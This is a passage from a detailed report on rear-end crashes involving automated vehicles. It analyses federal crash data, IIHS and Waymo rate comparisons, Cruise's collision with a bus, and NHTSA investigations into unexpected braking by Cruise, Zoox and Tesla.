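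Other ways of selecting serious crashes gave ratios between 0.077 and 0.150. These ratios still mainly reflect Waymo, which accounted for 79 percent of the driverless crashes in the comparison period. Without Waymo, the ratio was 0.143, but the interval ran from 0.00 to 0.45, so the evidence about other companies is much weaker.

### What happens if other drivers hit ADS vehicles more often

The method assumes that every vehicle is hit at the same rate per mile in the same conditions. An ADS that brakes abruptly or stops in unexpected places could make that assumption false. If other drivers hit ADS vehicles *c* times as often as human-driven ones, the struck count becomes *ckm* and the calculated ratio becomes *r*/(*ck*). The true ratio, *r*/*k*, is then *c* times the published figure.

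Goodall's results provide some values of *c* to try. These results come from older test fleets and include very minor crashes, so the table shows how sensitive Jang's result is to *c* but does not correct it. The table's ranges are Jang's interval multiplied by *c*, ignoring the uncertainty in *c*.

| How often others hit ADS vehicles, compared with human-driven ones | ADS striking rate compared with human drivers | Range |
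|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 0.12 | 0.05–0.23 |
| 2.3 times (Goodall, business and industrial areas) | 0.27 | 0.11–0.52 |
| 4.8 times (Goodall, all roads) | 0.58 | 0.24–1.10 |
| 8.3 times | 1.00 | 0.41–1.90 |

Other drivers would have to hit ADS vehicles about eight times as often for Jang's central estimate to show no advantage over human drivers. The 2.3 figure is a better guide than the 4.8 because it removes some of the effect of location. Dense traffic increases a car's chances of both hitting the vehicle ahead and being hit, so it doesn't bias the ratio the way odd braking does. By this rough test, ADS vehicles still have an advantage, though a smaller one.

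Jang saw no sign of the bias in the data. In several other crash types, ADS vehicles were stationary at impact far more often than human-driven vehicles in the same position, but in rear-end crashes they were stationary less often, at 52 percent against 65 percent. The lower share is weak reassurance about the braking problem Jang was checking for, because a vehicle hit during an abrupt slowdown may still be moving.

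Two features of robotaxi fleets also distort the selection of serious crashes, in opposite directions. Companies often tow a robotaxi that can't resume automated driving, even after light damage, so a minor bump from behind can count as a "serious" struck crash. This makes the ratio too low. Across the full set of reports, Jang found 791 crashes in which only the ADS vehicle was towed and 159 in which only the other vehicle was. But about 52 percent of the driverless vehicles had no passengers who could be injured. Some impacts from behind that would count as serious for a human-driven car are therefore left out, which makes the ratio too high. The ratio stayed well below 1 under different tow rules, so towing alone doesn't explain the imbalance.

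### Company narratives and the striking vehicle

Companies write the narratives in federal crash reports about their own vehicles. In a typical example from January 2026, reproduced by Platform Aeronaut, a car moved forward into a Waymo robotaxi queueing at a red light in San Francisco. The narrative is clear about which vehicle moved, but its only description of the damage is "Both vehicles sustained damage", which could mean a scratch or a crushed boot.

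Jang tested how much such wording can affect the coding of crashes by using a large language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to identify the striking vehicle from the narratives. Jang instructed it to use the point of contact and ignore fault. The recorded damage areas indicated that the ADS vehicle was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model's coding matched in only seven of them. Under the model's coding, the share of crashes in which the ADS vehicle appeared to be the striking vehicle fell from 10.7 to 4.1 percent. Jang attributed the drop to how companies frame their accounts and therefore used the damage areas for the main calculation.

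NHTSA's analysts had the damage fields as well as the narratives, so they probably did better than the model at recognising crashes in which the ADS vehicle was the striking vehicle. Even if they recognised only seven in every 26, as the model did, Wiacek's count of 12 such crashes would rise to about 45, or 10 percent of the rear-end total, and the ADS vehicle would still be the struck vehicle in the other 90 percent.

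Narratives also omit facts that companies enter elsewhere in the same report. Among crashes with an airbag deployment, at least 18 percent of narratives didn't mention the airbag, and among crashes for which the company had named a police agency, at least 46 percent didn't mention the police. A researcher who relied on the narratives alone would mistake some serious crashes for minor ones.

### How a Cruise robotaxi hit a San Francisco bus

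On 23 March 2023, a driverless vehicle operated by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, hit the back of an articulated city bus (two sections joined by a flexible connection) in San Francisco. Favarò and colleagues had expected automatic braking to make it "virtually impossible" for a properly engaged automated vehicle to run into the one ahead.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes how the robotaxi hit the bus. The bus was pulling out of a stop ahead of the robotaxi, and the ADS initially detected both its front and rear sections. As the bus moved into the robotaxi's lane, its rear section hid the front one. The bus then began to slow, but the software wrongly calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it. The ADS commanded the vehicle to brake too late to avoid the bus.

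The ADS had therefore detected the bus, but it relied more on its prediction of how the hidden section would move than on the slowing of the visible section. The error had the same effect as a long reaction time.

The Robot Report put the impact speed at about 10 mph, and CBS News' *GM Cruise recalls 300 robotaxis after crash involving bus* reported the company's statement that nobody was hurt. The federal counts include a handful of crashes like this one, in which a driverless vehicle struck another vehicle. But the faulty code, which Cruise had introduced in a software release on 12 January, was on every vehicle in the fleet and affected 300 automated driving systems.

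The fault occurred only in the unusual case where the ADS detected both sections of an articulated vehicle, the rear section completely hid the front, and the vehicle slowed down close to the robotaxi within the next few seconds. Cruise reported no other collisions from the same cause.

Cruise installed new software across the fleet on 25 March, two days after the crash, and concluded that the same situation would no longer lead to a collision. It did not disclose what the update changed, so outsiders can't tell whether it corrected the handling of articulated vehicles alone or of partly hidden vehicles more generally. Cruise decided on 29 March to file a voluntary recall and submitted the standard federal form, its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), on 3 April. There were no other owners to notify, because Cruise and General Motors owned all the vehicles.

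## Waymo's rear-end crashes per mile compared with human drivers

Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so researchers can calculate crash rates, which federal crash counts alone don't allow. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study, found that Waymo's driverless vehicles rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often per mile than human drivers did. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's vehicles 40 percent less often per mile than they did human-driven ones. The evidence for the first difference is strong, but the second estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no difference.

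### How IIHS chose comparable crashes

The study uses federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, before NHTSA let companies leave out many minor crashes. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 977 incidents involving Level 4 vehicles from all companies. They dropped 239 that fell outside the study's scope, such as a parking gate arm hitting a vehicle, and two with narratives too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

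Many of these crashes were too minor to appear in police records. Waymo estimates on its Safety Impact web page that in 41 percent of its reported vehicle collisions, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. The human crash data came from police reports in California, Arizona and Texas, so the researchers needed a way to exclude robotaxi crashes that would not have been reported to police if a human had been driving.

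The legal reporting threshold, typically $1,000 of damage, is a poor test for which crashes to compare. Robotaxis have expensive sensors, so even minor damage can exceed it. People also don't report every crash that meets the threshold. Around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), partly because drivers want to avoid higher insurance premiums.

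Teoh and colleagues read each crash narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to police if the vehicle had carried no company name or costly sensors. They answered yes, maybe or no after considering the impact, the damage, any injuries and the likely reason for any tow. They always answered yes if an airbag had deployed. They judged a police report unlikely if someone complained of pain but then left the scene. At least two of the three authors had to agree, and all three discussed the cases still in dispute.

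They answered yes for 80 of the 736 crashes and maybe for 79, together 22 percent. They kept both groups as "possibly police-reportable", a cautious choice because it can only raise Waymo's crash rate. Of the 262 rear-end crashes, 53 were in these groups.

As a check, the researchers looked for mentions of police involvement in the federal files and found them for 68 percent of the yes group, 42 percent of the maybe group and 16 percent of the no group. The steady decline suggests that the judgements have some basis. But because the no group is so large, its 16 percent amounts to about 92 crashes, slightly more than the 88 or so in the other two groups combined. These 92 are not necessarily mistakes, since police may attend a robotaxi crash that they would ignore if an ordinary car were involved. Some might still have entered a police database if a human had been driving.

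Jang used a language model to apply a similar test to the federal narratives. The result was yes or maybe for 27 percent of a comparable set. Adding or removing irrelevant details changed the result in about 18 percent of trials, so the 27 percent figure is a rough indication of how far another reader might differ from IIHS.

### Striking and struck rates

Of the 159 crashes that passed the test, 64 involved Waymo vehicles in driverless operation, which had covered about 50 million miles. The human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the urban areas around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin during the years Waymo operated there. The researchers excluded interstate and freeway crashes and mileage from the human data because Waymo's driverless vehicles did not yet use those roads.

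| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| All rear-end crashes | 19 | 0.38 | 1.27 | 0.30 | 0.19–0.47 |
| Two-vehicle rear-end, striking | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Two-vehicle rear-end, struck | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |

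The two human rates in the bottom rows are identical because each crash counts once in each role.

At the human rate, Waymo's vehicles would have been the striking vehicle in about 22 rear-end crashes and the struck vehicle in about 22. They were the striking vehicle in two. With a count this small, two more crashes would have doubled Waymo's striking rate, but it would still have been only 0.18 times the human rate. Even the top of the confidence interval, 0.37, implies 63 percent fewer striking crashes than human drivers.

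Waymo's vehicles were the struck vehicle in 13 crashes over 50 million miles, and nine more such crashes would have matched the human rate. The study's best estimate is a 40 percent reduction, but the interval for the ratio of Waymo's crash rate to the human rate extends to 1.03. Because that interval includes 1, meaning no difference, the data do not establish that there was a reduction.

Four of the 19 rear-end crashes fall outside the two-vehicle rows, presumably because they involved three or more vehicles. Subtracting the two-vehicle rates from the overall rates gives 0.08 of these crashes per million miles for Waymo and about 0.40 for human drivers. A comparison limited to two-vehicle crashes therefore leaves out nearly a third of human drivers' rear-end involvements. In a chain of collisions, the same vehicle can be both struck and striking, which makes the roles harder to separate.

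### Why the share and the rate disagree

David Kidd, who co-wrote the study, told the Arizona radio station KJZZ (2026) that being hit from behind was among Waymo's most common types of crash. That is true as a share of Waymo's crashes, but a listener could easily take it to mean that other drivers hit Waymo's vehicles unusually often.

| | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 64 | 900,509 |
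| Struck in a two-vehicle rear-end crash | 13 | 96,452 |
| Struck share of all crashes | 20% | 11% |
| Struck crashes per million miles | 0.26 | 0.43 |

The struck share is nearly twice as high for Waymo, while the rate is 40 percent lower. Both follow from the same counts. The ratio between the shares equals the rate ratio for struck crashes divided by the rate ratio for all crashes:

0.60 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 1.9

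Waymo's rate of being struck from behind was below the human rate, but by less than the 72 percent reduction for all other crash types combined. Being struck from behind therefore accounts for a larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' crashes.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. In 48 of them, or 62 percent, another vehicle had hit the robotaxi from behind. That share is about three times the 20 percent in the IIHS data, but it doesn't mean that the risk per mile tripled, because the two reviews selected crashes differently and the newer one didn't account for mileage.

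In 24 of those 48 crashes, the robotaxi had stopped at a stop sign or traffic light, where a following driver should expect it to stop. Another 13 happened while it was moving, six while it was yielding and four after it had stopped for a passenger. Unexpected behaviour by the robotaxi is a more plausible cause of some of these 23 crashes than of the 24 at stop signs and traffic lights.

### Waymo's own rate studies

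Waymo's researchers compare outcomes that both federal and police records contain, such as a reported injury or an airbag deployment, so that they do not have to judge crash narratives. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to 56.7 million driverless miles and sorted crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and injury crashes involving a single vehicle also fell significantly. Large reductions in these other types raise the share of remaining crashes that are rear-end collisions, as in the IIHS data.

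Waymo has since updated the comparison to 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reported in September that the company had for the first time expressed its results as a number of crashes avoided. The rear-end figures are these:

| Rear-end crashes in which | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
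|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone reported an injury | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 57 | 34 | −41% |

Both differences are statistically significant, but they are the smallest of the significant reductions in their categories. Injury crashes at intersections, by comparison, fell 96 percent. Waymo's rate of rear-end injury crashes is roughly half the human rate, yet these crashes make up nearly half of its injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected for human drivers.

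These figures combine striking and struck vehicles, but a rough calculation can separate them. In about half of the 169 expected crashes, or 85, the human-driven car would be the one struck. Waymo's vehicle was the one struck in 13 of the IIHS study's 15 two-vehicle crashes and in 97 percent of Wiacek's federal count. Applying those proportions to Waymo's 88 crashes gives 76 to 85 struck vehicles, so other drivers hit Waymo's vehicles almost as often as they would have hit human-driven ones. The same calculation for crashes with airbag deployments gives 29 to 33 struck vehicles, compared with an expected 29. By these estimates, nearly all of Waymo's advantage in rear-end crashes comes from rarely hitting the vehicle ahead.

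The injury calculation also depends on an adjustment for unreported crashes. Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32 percent of injury crashes are missing from police records. Without that adjustment, the expected total would drop from 169 to about 115, and Waymo's 88 would be only 23 percent lower. The expected number of struck vehicles would drop to about 57, fewer than Waymo's estimated 76 to 85. Some adjustment is justified, since a robotaxi company is much more likely than a private driver to report a minor injury. But the 32 percent figure is a national estimate, and reporting habits may differ between cities. The airbag figures, which have no such adjustment, also suggest that Waymo vehicles are struck at close to the human rate.

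That would fit well within the IIHS interval of 0.35 to 1.03. It would also support Jang's assumption that other drivers hit ADS and human-driven vehicles equally often. When Jang counted only crashes reported as having no operator of any kind, nearly all of them Waymo's, the ratio of striking to struck crashes was 0.114. If the assumption holds, Waymo's striking rate is about 11 percent of the human rate. If other drivers hit Waymo's vehicles only 0.60 times as often, it is about 7 percent. The direct IIHS estimate of 9 percent lies between the two. These calculations all use the same federal reports, so their agreement does not rule out errors in those reports.

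The higher rates Goodall found for early test fleets don't contradict this, because they include even the lightest bumps. Robotaxis could be bumped lightly more often than human-driven cars without being hit hard more often.

### How much the coding could matter

The IIHS finding that Waymo had a lower overall crash rate than human drivers would hold even if the researchers had misclassified many crashes. Waymo had 64 police-reportable crashes in driverless operation, out of 372 of any severity, and would have needed about 203 to match the human rate. The result for crashes in which a Waymo was rear-ended is much more sensitive to classification. If the researchers had classified crashes as reportable as often as Jang's model did, the count would have risen from 13 to about 16, and the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate would have risen from 0.60 to 0.74.

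The IIHS researchers may also have miscoded which vehicle struck the other. If they overlooked striking ADS vehicles as often as Jang's language model did, the true count would be about seven instead of two, and Waymo's striking rate would still be about two-thirds lower than the human rate.

### Empty vehicles

Robotaxis often travel empty. Teoh and colleagues found that nobody was aboard in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes. Hubbard (2026) reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that the company's cars had no passenger for nearly half of their recent miles in California.

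Fewer people can be hurt in a crash when the ADS vehicle is empty. Of the 31 crashes with nobody aboard, 25 (81 percent) caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 (55 percent) with passengers. In a broader set of driverless crashes, Jang estimated that empty vehicles accounted for about 42 percent of the gap between ADS and human drivers in the share of crashes that caused injuries.

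The effect is probably stronger when the robotaxi is the struck vehicle, because an empty robotaxi has no occupant to complain of neck pain and the crash may seem too minor to report. Some of the apparent 40 percent reduction in crashes where the robotaxi is struck could therefore be due to robotaxis driving without passengers.

Waymo answers that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash and that airbags deploy whether or not a vehicle is occupied. The airbag argument is the stronger one for rear-end crashes. The 41 percent reduction in airbag deployments is close to the 48 percent reduction in injuries, so empty vehicles can't explain most of the overall difference. They could still affect the comparison for struck vehicles alone, where the difference may be small.

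### Different streets, hours and drivers

Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes. None of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was above 45 mph, compared with about 20 percent for human drivers. Crash rates can't be calculated from these shares because mileage by speed limit isn't available for either group. Slower streets should make impacts lighter, which would favor Waymo in the comparison, but they also tend to have more junctions and queues, which create more chances to be hit from behind.

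Location causes a similar problem within cities. Waymo's San Francisco service covered roughly the city itself, while Teoh and colleagues used human crashes and mileage from an urban area that includes Oakland. Waymo weights human crash rates towards the places where its vehicles drive most. For injury crashes in San Francisco, the human rate is 1.27 per million miles in the IIHS baseline and 6.71 in Waymo's. Adjusting for unreported injuries would raise the IIHS figure only to about 1.9, so most of the gap must come from other choices, probably including the area covered and the weighting. Waymo's vehicles have a lower crash rate than either human baseline, but how much lower depends heavily on the baseline.

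The mix of cities matters much less. Weighting the human rates for the four cities by Waymo's mileage in each lowers the overall human rate from 4.06 to 3.84 crashes per million miles and changes Waymo's reduction only from 68 to 67 percent. The IIHS study gives rear-end rates only for the four cities combined, so those rates can't be reweighted this way.

Robotaxis also seem to drive more at night. About 41 percent of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes. Another Waymo study, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, covered 127 million miles and found that Waymo's injury and airbag rates were lower than human rates at every time examined. It also found that human crash rates peaked between midnight and 4 a.m., when they were at least twice the average. An average human baseline may therefore be slightly unfair to Waymo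 for crashes in general. For rear-end crashes it could instead favor Waymo, since there is less traffic to hit, or be hit by, in the middle of the night.

The human baseline is average driving, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo's striking rate is very low compared with that baseline, but its advantage over an alert, sober driver would be smaller. The baseline's mix of drivers affects the struck rates less, because the same population of human drivers does nearly all of the striking, whether the vehicle they hit is a Waymo or driven by a person.

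### Freeways and other companies

None of these rates covers freeways, so a low striking rate at 25 mph is encouraging but doesn't show how the system performs at 70 mph. Waymo began driverless freeway driving after the IIHS study period and still leaves those miles out of its comparisons because there are too few for a statistical test.

Waymo's rates do not apply to other robotaxi companies. Cruise's vehicles had 41 possibly police-reportable crashes in driverless operation. Seven of these (17 percent) were rear-end crashes, compared with 30 percent for Waymo, but Cruise's rate per mile is unknown. There is no equivalent rate for Level 2 systems either, so they cannot be compared with Waymo on this measure.

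## Unexpected braking by Cruise, Zoox and Tesla vehicles

An ADS that brakes needlessly can contribute to individual crashes, even though other drivers may hit Waymo's vehicles about as often as they hit human-driven ones. Since 2022, NHTSA has investigated unexpected braking by vehicles from Cruise, Tesla and Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox. It concluded that the Cruise and Zoox vehicles had contributed to 14 crashes, and both companies recalled their software. It found no collisions in the Tesla case and closed it without a recall.

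| | Cruise | Zoox | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | ADS | ADS | Autopilot, Full Self-Driving and cruise control |
| Opened | 12 December 2022 | 10 May 2024 | 16 February 2022 |
| Closed | 20 August 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 29 June 2026 |
| Vehicles | 1,194 | 258 | 695,000 |
| Crashes the vehicle contributed to | 10 | 4 | None identified |
| Crashes with injuries | 4 | 3 | None identified |
| Outcome | Recall 24E-067 | Recall 25E-019 | No recall |

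### Braking for people behind and beside the vehicle

NHTSA opened the Cruise case after three crashes in which the ADS braked hard because another road user was approaching quickly from behind. Each time, that road user then hit the back of the Cruise vehicle. All three Cruise vehicles had a safety driver aboard, and two people were hurt.

An ADS can brake unexpectedly because it wrongly predicts what someone behind the vehicle will do. For example, if it predicts that a cyclist close behind is about to swing out and cut across the vehicle's path, it may slow down to avoid a collision, but this causes one if the cyclist stays directly behind. Cruise listed wrong predictions of this kind as one cause of unexpected braking in its August 2024 recall report. It also found that its sensors were less precise when someone was very close, and that the ADS sometimes reacted wrongly to a supposed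 hazard ahead that was unrelated to the person behind.

NHTSA examined 7,632 hard-braking events by Cruise vehicles. That total includes every event above set thresholds, whether or not the braking was justified, so the ten crashes are better evidence. Four of the crashes involved a vulnerable road user and caused an injury. The investigation also covered Cruise vehicles that had stopped and become stuck in the road, but none of the cases the agency reviewed had led to a crash or injury.

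Cruise disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion and filed the recall to end the investigation. It counted eight possibly related collisions and told the agency that its vehicles braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers. The recall report gives no figures for either group, so outsiders can't check the comparison. Even if the comparison is right, it doesn't answer NHTSA's question, because a fleet that brakes unexpectedly less often than human drivers can still have a software fault that makes it brake when a cyclist comes up behind.

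The Zoox case began with two crashes involving Toyota Highlander test vehicles with safety drivers. According to Zoox, on 24 April 2024 a motorcyclist in Las Vegas was accelerating, apparently to overtake, when the Highlander braked unnecessarily hard for a bicyclist beside it. In San Francisco on 28 April, a motorcyclist riding between lanes of traffic came up quickly behind another Highlander and crossed from the left to the right side of its lane. The ADS wrongly anticipated a collision and braked. Both motorcyclists ran into the Highlanders, and NHTSA recorded minor injuries in each crash.

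NHTSA eventually attributed four collisions partly to Zoox's braking, all with vulnerable road users. Crash reports alone would have missed one of them, because it was not reportable under the General Order even before the 2025 rule change exempted many minor crashes.

Zoox updated the software in its test vehicles in July 2024 and in its driverless robotaxis that November, then filed the recall in March 2025. Claims Journal (2025) reported that one of the faults concerned bicyclists in or near an adjacent crosswalk. Zoox told NHTSA that neither fault had recurred since 28 April 2024 and that neither had occurred in its driverless vehicles. Like Cruise, Zoox doubted that it had a defect, because the situations were rare and the crashes minor.

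### Tesla's phantom braking

"Phantom braking" is the popular name for a car slowing down with nothing in its way. NHTSA had received 314 complaints about phantom braking when it opened the investigation into 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. The complaints covered Autopilot, Full Self-Driving and Tesla's adaptive cruise control, which counts as Level 1 when used alone. They did not concern automatic emergency braking (AEB), which is a separate system in these cars.

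After removing duplicates, the agency counted 25,900 reports from owners and Tesla. Drivers typically described slowing by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows across the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

A rough calculation suggests why these events didn't lead to collisions. If a Tesla loses 15 mph over two seconds, and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², the gap shrinks by about 7 metres. Losing 20 mph in one second, the harshest combination in the typical range, would shrink it by about 16 metres. At 70 mph, a driver only one second behind has a gap of 31 metres, so most drivers would have enough room, though a tailgater could still crash.

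The absence of collisions is fairly strong evidence, since an owner hit from behind after a false braking event would have had good reason to complain. If owners had reported every such collision, zero in 25,900 reports would put the upper 95 percent confidence limit at roughly one collision per 8,600 reports. That figure isn't comparable with Cruise's ten crashes in 7,632 events, because the Tesla reports came from people who thought the braking was wrong, while the Cruise events included ordinary hard stops, mostly on city streets.

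Complaints have since fallen, with NHTSA counting 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla's software updates in February and March 2022, which were meant to reduce unexpected slowing, probably helped. But complaints also rose and fell with publicity about recalls and the investigation, so they imperfectly measure how often the cars braked. The agency closed the case because it saw little demonstrated danger, but noted that this was not a finding that no defect exists.

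### Reports of hard braking in 2025 and 2026

Complaints about robotaxis have continued since the recalls. *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) described a review of workplace-injury records by the news site TechCrunch. A contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo had reported 11 injuries in 2025, caused largely by aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix missed more than 150 days of work after the vehicle braked for no known reason. Zoox drivers described repeated hard braking, sometimes for nonexistent road debris.

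Zoox's test drivers also told TechCrunch that the Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. The recall may still have worked, because Zoox had corrected the vehicles' responses to nearby cyclists and fast-approaching riders, and braking for nonexistent debris is a different fault.

Waymo and Zoox both compared the injuries with the millions of miles their test fleets had driven, and Zoox added that hard braking is sometimes necessary. These are fair points about frequency, but they don't account for the unexplained cases. Crash researchers can also easily miss these injuries, because a stop that hurts an occupant without any impact isn't a crash.

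In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into nearly the opposite problem. Vehicles using the ADS of another company, Avride, had changed lanes into other vehicles and failed to avoid objects in the road. The agency included the system's "assertiveness" in its description of the subject. A company that makes its software less cautious to prevent needless stops could have crashes like these.

### How an automated vehicle comes to brake for no good reason

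An automated vehicle has to detect what is around it, predict where each object will go, and plan a response. An error at any of these steps can cause needless braking, and the remedy depends on which step failed.

In a false detection, the system registers an obstacle that isn't there. CarComplaintData's *Recall 24V440000* (2024), a copy of a Ford recall notice, attributes this to a radar unit misaligned at the factory. The car's adaptive cruise control could mistake an overhead object for one in its path and slow down or stop. NHTSA found that some of Tesla's data matched the company's switch in mid-2021 from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone. Without a radar reading to contradict it, a camera-only system might mistake a shadow for an obstacle, but the agency did not establish that this caused the braking.

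A wrong prediction occurs when the software detects a real object but misjudges its path. In the San Francisco Zoox crash, for example, the motorcyclist was not on the collision course that the ADS had calculated. The ADS has only a fraction of a second to respond, so it must act before it is clear whether a rider moving sideways within a lane is about to pass or fall.

Cautious planning can cause unexpected braking even when detection and prediction are sound. In Las Vegas, the Zoox vehicle braked for a real bicyclist, but harder than necessary. A planner tends to make this mistake if it gives great weight to the person beside the vehicle and little to the person behind it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024), a letter to Zoox, focused on this kind of event. In both of the crashes that prompted the letter, the vehicle had braked for someone who was not ahead of its front edge.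 A following driver looking past the vehicle would probably not have seen a reason to stop.

### What people in the vehicle can do

In a Level 2 car, the driver can override unexpected braking by pressing the accelerator, as most of the Tesla owners who complained had done. They could also switch the feature off, since the problem did not occur without it. Overriding a false AEB activation seems to be harder. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023) triggered emergency braking for no reason while 32 people used a Level 2 system in a driving simulator. Twenty-five could not override it with the accelerator, even though half the group had received the kind of information found in car manuals.

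The two results are compatible because the situations differed. The Tesla complaints concerned cruise-control braking that often lasted a second or more, and many owners may have experienced it before. The simulator drivers faced an emergency stop. The correct response was to accelerate, which is the opposite of what most people do when a car brakes sharply.

The driver also has very little time to override unexpected braking. A vehicle that brakes at 7 m/s² from 30 mph slows to about 14 mph after one second and 6.5 mph after 1.5 seconds. Paula and colleagues cite a German review that put drivers' braking reaction times to surprising events at 1.0 to 1.5 seconds. If pressing the accelerator takes as long, the driver can shorten the braking but can't prevent most of the loss of speed. This may be why trained safety drivers did not prevent the Cruise and Zoox crashes.

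Nobody aboard a driverless vehicle can override its braking, because passengers in the back seat can't reach the pedals and some vehicles have none. Tesla's two-seat Cybercab, which began carrying paying passengers in Austin in September 2026, has no permanently attached steering wheel, brake pedal or accelerator, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Nearly 1,000 Tesla Cybercabs* (2026). A remote assistant would have to notice the mistaken braking and respond within about two seconds, so in practice only the software can release the brakes in time.

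### The same 16-metre gap with different braking

The effect of braking on the driver behind depends on how hard the vehicle ahead brakes and whether that driver expects it. Suppose two vehicles are travelling at 30 mph, 16 metres (about 1.2 seconds) apart, and the follower can brake at 6 m/s². A surprised driver reacts after 1.5 seconds, while one who expects a stop reacts after about 0.7 seconds, the figure in the German review.

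| Lead vehicle brakes at | Follower's reaction | Gap needed | Result with 16 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s² | 1.5 s | 22 m | Hits the lead vehicle at about 19 mph |
| 7 m/s² | 0.7 s | 12 m | Stops with about 4 m to spare |
| 3.9 m/s² | 1.5 s | 12 m | Stops with about 4 m to spare |
| 3 m/s² | 1.5 s | 7 m | Comes no closer than about 9 m |

The first three rows use the gap formula given earlier. The last row needs a different calculation, because the follower brakes harder than the lead vehicle. The gap shrinks for as long as the follower is the faster of the two, so the closest point comes when their speeds are equal:

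3*T* = 6(*T* − 1.5), which gives *T* = 3 seconds

By then, the lead vehicle has travelled 26.7 metres since it began to brake and the follower 33.5 metres. The difference, 6.8 metres, is the smallest safe gap. The earlier formula gives only 5.1 metres.

The 3.9 m/s² in the table is 0.4 g, the level above which NHTSA asked Zoox to count braking events. A surprised follower 16 metres behind can avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead brakes at up to about 4.7 m/s², so many of the events in such a count would not have endangered an ordinary follower at city speeds. But a motorcyclist who is catching up has less room. A rider doing 40 mph when the gap is 16 metres can react after 1.5 seconds and still slow down in time if the vehicle ahead holds its speed. If the vehicle brakes at even 3 m/s², the rider needs about 23 metres and will hit it unless they steer around it.

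### Is the follower responsible, or the vehicle that stopped?

One view is that the driver behind is responsible for leaving enough room to stop, whatever the vehicle ahead does. The lead vehicle may have to brake suddenly if, for example, a child runs into the road. In the 16-metre example, a two-second gap would have been about 27 metres, enough even for the hardest braking in the table. Understanding AI's review of serious crashes involving driverless Waymo vehicles supports this view, since many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

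The opposing view is that an unusual stop is itself a cause of the collision. NHTSA argued to Zoox that the danger is greatest for people behind who are "unable to reasonably anticipate or react to the unexpected sudden braking". The table also supports this view. With the same gap and the same hard braking, a follower who expects the stop avoids the crash, while one who doesn't hits the vehicle at 19 mph. Drivers choose their following distance partly by what they can see ahead, and that judgement fails when a vehicle stops for no visible reason.

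Both views can be true of the same crash. In the 16-metre example, either a longer gap or gentler braking would have prevented the collision. The disagreement is about which party should have to change. An insurer dividing the cost of one crash may well look first at the follower's gap. For a regulator looking for defects, a needless stop is worth correcting even if the follower was careless, because one software update can remove it from a whole fleet, and no similar fix exists for the drivers behind.

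It is harder to establish how often the struck vehicle makes a large contribution to the crash. Teoh and colleagues used company narratives to judge which vehicle was the main contributor. In the 53 rear-end crashes that people might have reported to police, the ADS vehicle was the striking vehicle in about 6 percent (about three crashes) but a likely or possible main contributor in 13 percent (about seven). The ADS vehicle may therefore have been the main contributor in at least four crashes in which another vehicle hit it from behind, or about one in twelve of the crashes in which it was struck. The true number could be higher because the narratives seldom describe how sharply the struck vehicle had braked.

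Most ADS vehicles hit from behind had already stopped. This is a good defence of a robotaxi that was waiting at a red light, because the follower had ample warning. But it doesn't exclude abrupt braking, since a vehicle that has only just come to rest also counts as stopped. In the 16-metre example, the lead vehicle comes to rest 1.9 seconds after it starts to brake, and the follower hits it about 0.4 seconds later.

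In the data that Teoh and colleagues reviewed, ADS vehicles were stationary in 429 of 736 crashes of all types. Only 14 percent of those 429 seemed serious enough for a police report, compared with 43 percent of crashes in which the ADS vehicle was moving at 11 to 24 mph. Most impacts with stationary vehicles were therefore light, which fits a driver creeping forward in a queue better than one arriving at 19 mph behind a vehicle that has suddenly stopped. This evidence is limited because the 429 include crashes in which another driver reversed into the ADS vehicle, and because 61 of the 429 seemed serious enough to report.

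A record of speed and braking in the several seconds before a crash would settle most individual cases. NHTSA asked Zoox for this information, including peak deceleration, the speed when braking began and a timeline of the 30 seconds before each incident. Public crash reports don't include this information.

### How people drive behind automated vehicles

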